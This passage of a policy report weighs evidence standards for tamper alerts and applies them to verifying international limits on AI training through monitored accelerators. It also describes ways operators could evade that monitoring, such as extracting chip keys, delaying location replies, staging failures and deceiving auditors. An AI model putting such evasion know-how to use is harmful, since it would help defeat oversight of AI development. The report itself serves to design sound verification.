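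Punishing an honest user does much more harm. If it is 19 times as bad as letting a tamperer go, the authority needs odds of 19 to 1 that the user tampered, a probability of 95%. Schauer and Zeckhauser use roughly this figure for proof beyond reasonable doubt. The last column of the table gives the likelihood ratio that the combined evidence must reach if 1% of users tamper.

| Decision | Harm ÷ benefit | Probability needed | Likelihood ratio needed |
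|---|---|---|---|
| Inspect the device | 1 ÷ 10 | 9% | 10 |
| Charge for unrecorded electricity | 1 ÷ 1 | 50% | 99 |
| Punish the user | 19 ÷ 1 | 95% | 1,881 |

The alert alone has a likelihood ratio of about 24, which is enough only for an inspection. The alert and the separate second check together have a ratio of 427.5 (23.75 × 18), enough to correct a bill but not to punish anyone. Punishment would also require an inspection finding at least 4.4 times as likely with tampering as without it. A soldered-in bypass should easily exceed that.

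These thresholds depend on value judgements about the harm each kind of error does. The eighteenth-century jurist William Blackstone thought it better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer, which implies a threshold of about 91%. Schauer and Zeckhauser also cite ratios from 5 to 1 up to 99 to 1, which imply thresholds of 83% to 99%. The alert and the separate check together reach 81%, which is below all of these thresholds. *Quantifying Reasonable Doubt* (Pi, Parisi and Luppi, 2018) proposes defining reasonable doubt as the standard that minimises the expected social harm from false convictions and false acquittals. This definition makes the trade-off explicit, but somebody still has to decide how bad each error is.

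A low threshold can also be right for some decisions about people. Schauer and Zeckhauser argue that a school might reject a job applicant over a 6% chance that the person sexually harasses students, if there are other candidates and nobody learns the reason. They add that a school acting on such a low probability may have a stronger duty to investigate first. They would demand more certainty when the decision is public, carries a stigma or takes away something the person already has, all of which apply to sending a tag wearer back to jail.

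The cost of investigating further also matters. Kaplow points out that an authority may be right to drop a case with stronger evidence and continue one with weaker evidence if the first would be much more expensive to investigate. A faint suspicion can justify reading a log remotely, but a six-hour trip to a farm should require stronger evidence.

#### Does the base rate excuse too much?

Kaplow raises a more basic objection to letting the base rate decide who is punished. If penalties are meant to deter people, the best threshold of proof depends on how many harmful acts it would prevent and how much legitimate activity it would discourage, and the existing base rate plays no direct role. Tampering may be rare because people expect punishment, so an authority that demanded more proof because tampering is rare might make it more common.

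This is a good reason not to treat the 1% as fixed, but it doesn't justify punishing people over a single alert. Kaplow's basic formula leaves out the social cost of sanctions, including the serious harm of jailing an honest wearer. Punishing people on weak evidence can also discourage legitimate activity. For example, a wearer might turn down a warehouse job because the building blocks the satellite signal.

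Cook County cut the threshold for a major violation from 48 hours' absence to three. The change is easy to defend if a judge first finds out why the wearer was away, but much harder if the police arrest the wearer before anyone has asked. CBS News notes that warrants can follow when people fail to comply.

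## Which of these lessons hold for monitored AI accelerators?

The lessons about reading evidence mostly hold for AI accelerators, because a chip that stops reporting or a broken seal is as ambiguous as a gap in a tachograph record. The lessons about legal duties and presumptions depend more on the operator's cooperation. Under an international agreement, the operator may be a government that controls the site and that no court can force to hand over evidence.

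In papers on verification, the *prover* is the side that has to show its compliance, and the *verifier* is the side that checks it. In an agreement between the United States and China, each country would be both.

### What monitoring would involve

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes banning AI training that uses more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, and requiring approval and monitoring for training that uses more than 10²². Any group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100, a widely used accelerator, would have to be in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the agreement would also cover facilities much smaller than the largest data centres.

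Inspectors could combine several methods:

- **Attestation:** the chip sends a signed message stating its identity and what firmware or software it is running. The signature depends on a secret key stored in the chip.
- **Location checks:** servers in known places send the chip a message and time the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply that takes 10 milliseconds comes from at most 1,500 km away.
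- **Tamper-evident enclosures:** the housing or seal shows if somebody has opened it.
- **Inspections:** people count the chips, examine the seals and check the cabling.

An operator can delay a chip's reply but can't make it arrive early. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* points out that delaying replies would probably produce a suspiciously wide range of possible locations. But a congested network also delays replies, so a wide range doesn't prove tampering.

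Stealing the key is a more serious attack. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) warn that anyone who extracts the key can fake the chip's location. In *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, Tee and Happel suggest recognising each chip by its physical characteristics instead. Their method re-identified up to 100% of chips, but only in small tests.

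Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence software already collects data on a chip's health and checks cryptographically that the chip runs approved firmware. According to Converge Digest, it is free for Nvidia's last three generations of data-centre chips. *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips* (IANS, 2026) reports that Nvidia will require "neoclouds" (companies that rent out AI chips) outside the United States to use the software to verify the identity and location of their chips for audits by the US Commerce Department.

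These checks enforce American export controls, not an agreement between rivals. The Chip Security Act, a US bill that would require location verification for exported chips, would do the same. In November 2026 it was one of three chip-security bills that might become part of the annual defence bill, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026).

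Treaty verification needs more than this. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) rated 20 hardware mechanisms and found that the ones treaties need most are the least mature. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues judge that states cannot yet verify rules about computation in data centres, but could after five years of serious effort.

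### How often do chips fail?

*From Detection to Recovery* (2026) cites an estimate that a cluster of 100,000 GPUs would have a failure about every 30 minutes at current failure rates. *MCCL* (2026) gives a similar figure for network links alone. If links last five years on average, a cluster with 100,000 of them would have one fail about every 26 minutes.

The figures show that a verifier can't treat every interruption as an emergency. If a government staged one failure a week in such a cluster, it would be hidden among some 336 genuine ones. But neither figure is a count of silent chips. A broken link can stop a training job while the chip still answers through another connection, and a healthy chip goes silent when a technician switches it off.

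Faults in AI clusters often lie outside the chip. *From Noisy Telemetry to Actionable Warnings* (Sun, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) covers a cluster of more than 1,000 GPUs at ByteDance, where 41% of fault tickets concerned hardware, 46% software, and 13% the building or its environment. Some optional readings from the chips also disappeared for days at a time, so missing data doesn't show that a chip has failed, let alone that someone has tampered with it.

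New accelerator models may need their own baseline failure rate. *SIGMA* (2025) describes frequent disruptions in clusters of newly introduced accelerators. A verifier that judged them by an older model's failure rate would too readily suspect their operators of tampering.

### What the proposals say about a silent chip or broken seal

*A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, by Cankaya, has the most detailed discussion. In its design, devices called network taps record the traffic entering and leaving the AI servers. They send the verifier only *hashes*, short codes that no longer match if anyone alters the data, while the prover keeps the data itself. Later, the verifier picks some hashes at random, and the prover must feed the matching data into a secure set of computers that repeats the calculation.

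| Result of the check | Consequence |
|---|---|
| The data are missing or don't match the hash | The prover has failed the check |
| The repeated calculation gives a different result | Investigation |
| The checking computers disagree with each other | Investigation |

A verifier can't tell from a mismatch alone what caused it, which Cankaya calls the attribution problem. The cause could be cheating, a bit flipped by a cosmic ray, or a bug in the checking software. Provers have less to fear from detection if they can blame malfunctions, but a verifier who treats every malfunction as a violation will soon destroy the agreement.

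Cankaya therefore wants tests that identify the usual false alarms and a procedure, agreed in advance, that always ends by attributing the problem to either technical error or malice. The paper leaves open what the investigation would involve, partly because that is a political question, and Cankaya asks readers how to satisfy both sides.

No procedure can always find the cause, as the Madrid case of the 24 bracelet separations illustrates. An agreement therefore also needs a rule for cases that remain unexplained.

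Scher and colleagues offer such a rule, which sets the next step without requiring anyone to decide who was to blame. If verification can't give enough assurance about certain chips, the operator must switch them off and inspectors must verify that they stay off.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) lists responses to ambiguous findings in order of severity. The verifier can ask for clarification, investigate the suspicious site or activity, demand more intrusive checks, or demand that the prover switch off some or all of its clusters. The parties enforcing the agreement can also impose partial penalties. The list doesn't specify which response a broken seal or a chip that stops reporting should trigger.

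### Which lessons carry over?

The table gives the condition under which each lesson should hold for accelerators. Ideas marked "Inference" come from experience with the older devices rather than from a verification paper.

| Lesson | Condition | Where the idea comes from |
|---|---|---|
| An alert's label doesn't establish the cause | None | Cankaya, for mismatches; inference for seals and silence |
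| Use an independent second source | The operator can't disable or falsify both | Baker and colleagues |
| Report, repair and keep a substitute record | Unmonitored chips stay off, or someone can check the record | Inference, with the shutdown rule from Scher and colleagues |
| Inspect before punishing | Inspectors get in quickly | CSET's *Tracking AI Chips*; Baker and colleagues |
| Publish defects by version | Both sides can reproduce the defect | Inference |
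| Secure the raw logs | The verifier receives hashes as events happen | Cankaya |
| Keep the failed part | Neither side can open it alone | Inference |
| Limit presumptions to broken seals and refused access | The verifier has ruled out its own staff and ordinary damage | Baker and colleagues, for refusal; inference for seals |

#### Labels and early symptoms

Fleet Intelligence reports memory errors, temperature and power use alongside its firmware checks. Treating every failed firmware check as tampering and every memory error as a fault could misclassify both. Tachographs already make this mistake, recording a loose power cable as possible fraud and tampering with a magnet as a "sensor fault".

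A chip's earlier readings are more useful than the label. Sun and colleagues' system for predicting failures from such readings gave warning of 80% of overheating failures, typically about 23 hours ahead. If a chip had been getting hotter for a day before it stopped reporting, a fault is a reasonable explanation. But the system predicted only a third of the failures from uncorrectable memory errors, so a chip that fails without warning isn't necessarily suspicious.

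This test assumes that the operator didn't cause the symptoms. A driver can't easily make a motion sensor wear out at a chosen time, but whoever runs a data centre can make accelerators overheat by turning down the cooling. The readings also come from software on the operator's servers, and a government could alter that software.

Failure rates can help test an excuse. Baker and colleagues cite a 2011 study that found up to one random memory error per billion hours of operation, and a 2015 study that found up to 30. At those rates, 100,000 devices would have at most about 26 errors a year. A prover who blamed cosmic rays for daily mismatches would not be believable, although a software bug could still be the cause.

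#### A second source the operator doesn't control

Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent layers of verification, including security features in the chip, network taps, sensors that measure power use, and information from employees. If a chip stops responding but its power sensor still shows heavy use, the mismatch is similar to one in a tachograph when satellite positioning shows the truck moving but the gearbox sensor shows it standing still.

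It is also just as ambiguous, because the chip may have lost its network connection during legitimate work. Ansari adds that power use alone can't distinguish AI training from a climate simulation, and that no published study gives a false positive rate for detecting training this way.

The second source can fail along with the first even if it runs on separate hardware. A power cut, whether accidental or arranged by the operator, could stop the chip, the tap and the sensor from reporting at the same time. The sensor would need a backup battery and its own line to the verifier. Otherwise it would add as little as the second check in the earlier calculation, which shared a defect with the first and left 79% of alerts false.

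Cankaya applies the same reasoning to the computers that repeat the calculations. At least three computers should do this, each from a different supply chain. The prover, the verifier and a third party should each trust one of them. The computers also shouldn't share much code, because a common bug could make them all wrong in the same way.

#### Report, repair and switch off

Truck drivers may keep working with a broken recorder for a limited time, normally eight days under the American rule, if they log their hours by hand. Accelerators need a stricter rule, because several chips that are not reporting at the same time may be able to work together.

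A rough calculation shows how much the repair deadline matters. An H100 can perform about 2 × 10¹⁵ operations a second at most. At half that speed, a training run of 10²⁴ operations takes one chip a billion seconds, or about 280,000 hours. Suppose each of the 48 daily failures in a large cluster silences one chip, and that all the silent chips secretly keep working together:

| Time allowed for repair | Chips silent at once | Time to reach 10²⁴ operations |
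|---|---|---|
| One day | 48 | About eight months |
| Eight days | 384 | About one month |

This is a worst case, since most chips that stop reporting are broken, and a cheat would have to connect the working ones without anyone noticing. But newer chips are faster and would need less time. The agreement should therefore limit the total hours chips spend unmonitored, as well as the number of failures.

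Cankaya proposes that the two sides agree on a related limit, on the rate of faults in the verifier's device, because deliberate faults could leak information one bit at a time. If they also set a limit for silent chips, exceeding it would give the verifier a clear reason to investigate without accusing anyone. The prover would know the limit too and could stage failures up to it, which is another reason to keep it low.

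Switching off unmonitored chips is a better default than letting them run with a handwritten log. If the network tap has failed, the verifier has no hashes for that period, and the operator could write the log afterwards. The rule would also usually cost little. At $2 an hour, the price Baker and colleagues assume for an H100, keeping 48 chips off for a day costs about $2,300. Switching off all 100,000 chips would cost $4.8 million a day, so the rule should apply to the affected chips and not automatically to the whole site.

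Reporting duties can also help show who was responsible. Baker and colleagues suggest that a cloud company or host government would normally notice a violation before a foreign verifier. If it stays silent, that may indicate that it was involved, but this inference is fair only if it could have noticed the violation.

#### Inspection, without advance notice

CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, recommends using automated location checks to generate leads and physical inspections to investigate them. EU law treats remote tachograph readings in much the same way.

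The inspection has to come quickly. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that the bill lists "periodic" site audits as one possible safeguard without requiring them to be random or at short notice. An operator who knows the date can move equipment beforehand. US prosecutors accuse a co-founder of the server company Supermicro of conspiring to smuggle servers to China (The Next Web, 2026). They say the scheme involved using heat guns to swap serial numbers and setting up dummy servers to fool auditors. He has pleaded not guilty.

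Inspectors should also check some chips that have raised no alert. If 1% of the chips in a large facility are fakes, a random sample of 300 has a 95% chance of including at least one. This assumes that inspectors recognise every fake they examine. If they miss half, they need a sample of about 600. Scher and Thiergart note that ordinary serial numbers aren't reliable against a determined cheat, so inspectors would need a better way to identify each chip.

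Some protective housings would destroy the chip when they detect tampering, making inspection impossible. Scher and Thiergart rate the feasibility of such designs as medium and expect them to take one to five years. A thief would get nothing useful from the chip. But if vibration or a faulty sensor triggers the mechanism, the operator loses an expensive chip before anyone has investigated the cause, and the investigator may lose the evidence. Ansari argues that governance hardware should make tampering evident but need not prevent it completely, as with nuclear inspections. This standard also fits the rule of inspecting before punishing.

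#### Defect notices that both sides can test

Accelerators need defect notices like Stoneridge's, which told inspectors how to recognise a false event. *AIReSim* (2026) distinguishes random failures from systematic ones, which recur on the same servers, so operators can avoid them by not using those servers. A verifier could make a similar distinction before suspecting an operator.

Attestation would make the notices easier to apply, because the chip reports its firmware version. The notices should also set a deadline for installing a corrected version, or a prover could keep the old version and use it as an excuse indefinitely.

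Both sides must believe the manufacturer's defect notice, which is difficult to ensure. The Chinese government might suspect that a notice from Nvidia was an attempt to excuse American violations, and the American government might distrust one from Huawei. Each side should therefore be able to buy the chip, install the affected firmware and reproduce the defect.

#### Who holds the logs?

In Cankaya's design, the prover keeps the confidential data and the verifier holds the hashes. Neither side can rewrite the record unnoticed, and the prover doesn't have to reveal its models or its customers' data. If the data disappear, the prover fails the check.

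In Spain, missing ankle monitor files counted against the prosecution, which was fair because the wearers didn't control the files. An operator of monitored AI accelerators controls its own storage and can keep several copies, so it could be fair to count missing records against the operator. That would still be too harsh if a fire destroyed every copy, so an agreement could accept such an explanation when the operator reports the loss immediately and inspectors can confirm the cause.

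Existing systems aren't designed for monitoring between rivals. Fleet Intelligence sends its data to an Nvidia cloud service, according to Converge Digest, although anyone can examine the code that collects the data. Under the Chip Security Act, companies would keep the location data and notify the authorities only if they had credible evidence of diversion or tampering, according to the CAIS Action Fund, an advocacy group that supports the bill. CSET would rather have a third party certified by the Commerce Department run the location servers, to avoid conflicts of interest. That may work for American export controls, but China would have little reason to trust a company certified by the US government.

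#### What happens to the broken chip

An operator would normally throw away a failed chip or return it to the manufacturer, and either could remove the best evidence of what went wrong. If only the operator examined the chip, the verifier could doubt the findings, as the arbitrators did in the Madrid gas case.

Both sides could instead seal the part and open it together, much as under Brazil's rules for suspect meters. Baker and colleagues suggest tracking random samples of chips from the factory until they are destroyed, so the agreement could include failed chips in the same system.

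Joint examination may expose secrets, because a server's storage drives can contain a company's models or its customers' data. Wiping them first might erase the logs needed to explain the failure. The examination could take place inside the operator's building, with the prover's staff watching and only the agreed findings leaving the room.

At 48 failures a day, nobody could examine every failed part. Inspectors could take a random sample, plus any chip with a broken seal or contradictory readings. The operator would have to keep all the failed parts until the inspectors had chosen which to take.

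#### Presume little from silence

Baker and colleagues note that an agreement could presume a violation when a party refuses to cooperate, as happens in nuclear non-proliferation. Refusal is a better basis for that presumption than a chip's silence, because a chip can stop reporting when it malfunctions, while turning away inspectors is deliberate.

A state might still refuse an inspection for a legitimate reason, such as secret military work in the next room. It should then have to offer another way to check, for example by moving the chips to a different room under supervision. If it offers nothing, inspectors could require a shutdown without having to find that it cheated.

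Treaty inspectors should be more cautious about inferring tampering from a broken seal. Florida's condition for altered meters is that a deliberate act must be the only possible explanation. If inspectors applied that condition to seals, they would first have to rule out transport damage, heat and their own mistakes. They should also record every seal they break themselves, as EU tachograph inspectors do.

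### Where the comparison breaks down

A truck driver tampering with a tachograph usually has a switch or a magnet, while a government tampering with monitored AI accelerators has engineers, intelligence agencies and its own copies of the monitoring equipment. Cankaya warns that a government could practise attacks on these copies and use only the attacks that worked reliably. It could also learn which staged failures look most like real ones.

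The same paper sees one advantage for the verifier. A government that wants to stay in the agreement has to cheat secretly every time, and a single discovery could expose it. Cheating doesn't pay if

chance of detection × cost of being caught > expected gain

Suppose the gain from cheating is 10, the penalty for being caught is 30 and the chance of detection is 50%. The expected penalty is 15, so cheating is not worthwhile. But if the verifier dismisses half of the detected cases as malfunctions, the expected penalty falls to 7.5 and cheating becomes worthwhile. Deterrence therefore depends on the chance that the verifier will both notice the anomaly and attribute it correctly.

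#### No court to settle the dispute

When a driver denies tampering, a court can examine the parts, hear witnesses and impose a penalty. A state, however, can usually refuse to appear before an international court unless it has accepted that court's jurisdiction. Baker and colleagues list measures that other states could take themselves, from withdrawing their own compliance to sanctions and even attacks.

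The standard of proof then becomes partly political, because each government decides what it believes. Cankaya cites the false assessment of Iraq's weapons of mass destruction as a warning against escalating over ambiguous technical evidence. Baker and colleagues point to the permanent consultative commissions of past arms control agreements, where experts from both sides discussed unclear findings. Such a commission can't compel anyone, but it gives the prover a chance to explain a broken seal before an accusation becomes public.

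#### A manufacturer on one side

Tachograph makers sell to both drivers and inspectors and have no obvious reason to favour one country, but a prover may suspect an AI chip maker of doing so. *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips* (Schneier, 2025) quotes a report that China's cyber regulator had questioned Nvidia over alleged location tracking and remote shutdown in its H20 chip. Whether or not the allegation was true, a prover who distrusts the manufacturer can blame sabotage when a chip stops reporting.

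The verifier may distrust the manufacturer as well. Baker and colleagues call untrusted supply chains a major obstacle to using the chip's own security features, especially between the United States and China. They think separate devices that both sides have examined may be easier to trust, although those could also contain hidden functions.

#### Rare violations and no past inspections

Electricity companies can estimate how common theft is from hundreds of thousands of past visits. No such record of treaty inspections exists for AI chips. A verifier can't reuse the 1% from the earlier calculation, because nobody knows whether violations would be ten times rarer or more common.

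Baker and colleagues call for pilot programmes and for teams that try to defeat the equipment. Pilots with cooperative data centres could measure how often honest operators' devices raise alerts, and the teams' attempts could measure how often the system detects tampering. Neither would show how many governments would cheat, so the verifier should calculate the probability that an alert indicates tampering under several assumed rates of cheating.

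A violation could also be far more serious than a month of stolen electricity, which is a reason to inspect even when the evidence is weak. Punishment should wait for stronger evidence, because a false accusation could end the agreement and restart the race it was meant to prevent. While the cause is unclear, the safest response is a measure the parties can reverse, such as briefly shutting down the affected chips.

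#### Thousands of identical chips

Accelerators are easier to compare with one another than tachographs, because a truck has one motion sensor while a data centre has thousands of identical chips doing similar work. Sun and colleagues compare each GPU with up to seven others running the same task on the same machine. If all of them slow down together, the workload has probably changed, but if only one does, that chip probably has a problem.

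A verifier could use the same comparison to find unusual chips, but a failure shared by many chips would not rule out tampering. A warning shared by hundreds of trucks points to a defect because the drivers act separately. The chips in a data centre all have the same operator, and a single government order could stop a thousand of them from reporting.

Comparing failure rates across countries can restore some of the evidence. If chips with the same firmware fail at the same rate in American and Chinese data centres, a defect is much more likely than a coordinated deception by rivals. Both sides would have to share failure statistics by chip model and firmware version, including for sites where nobody suspects a violation.
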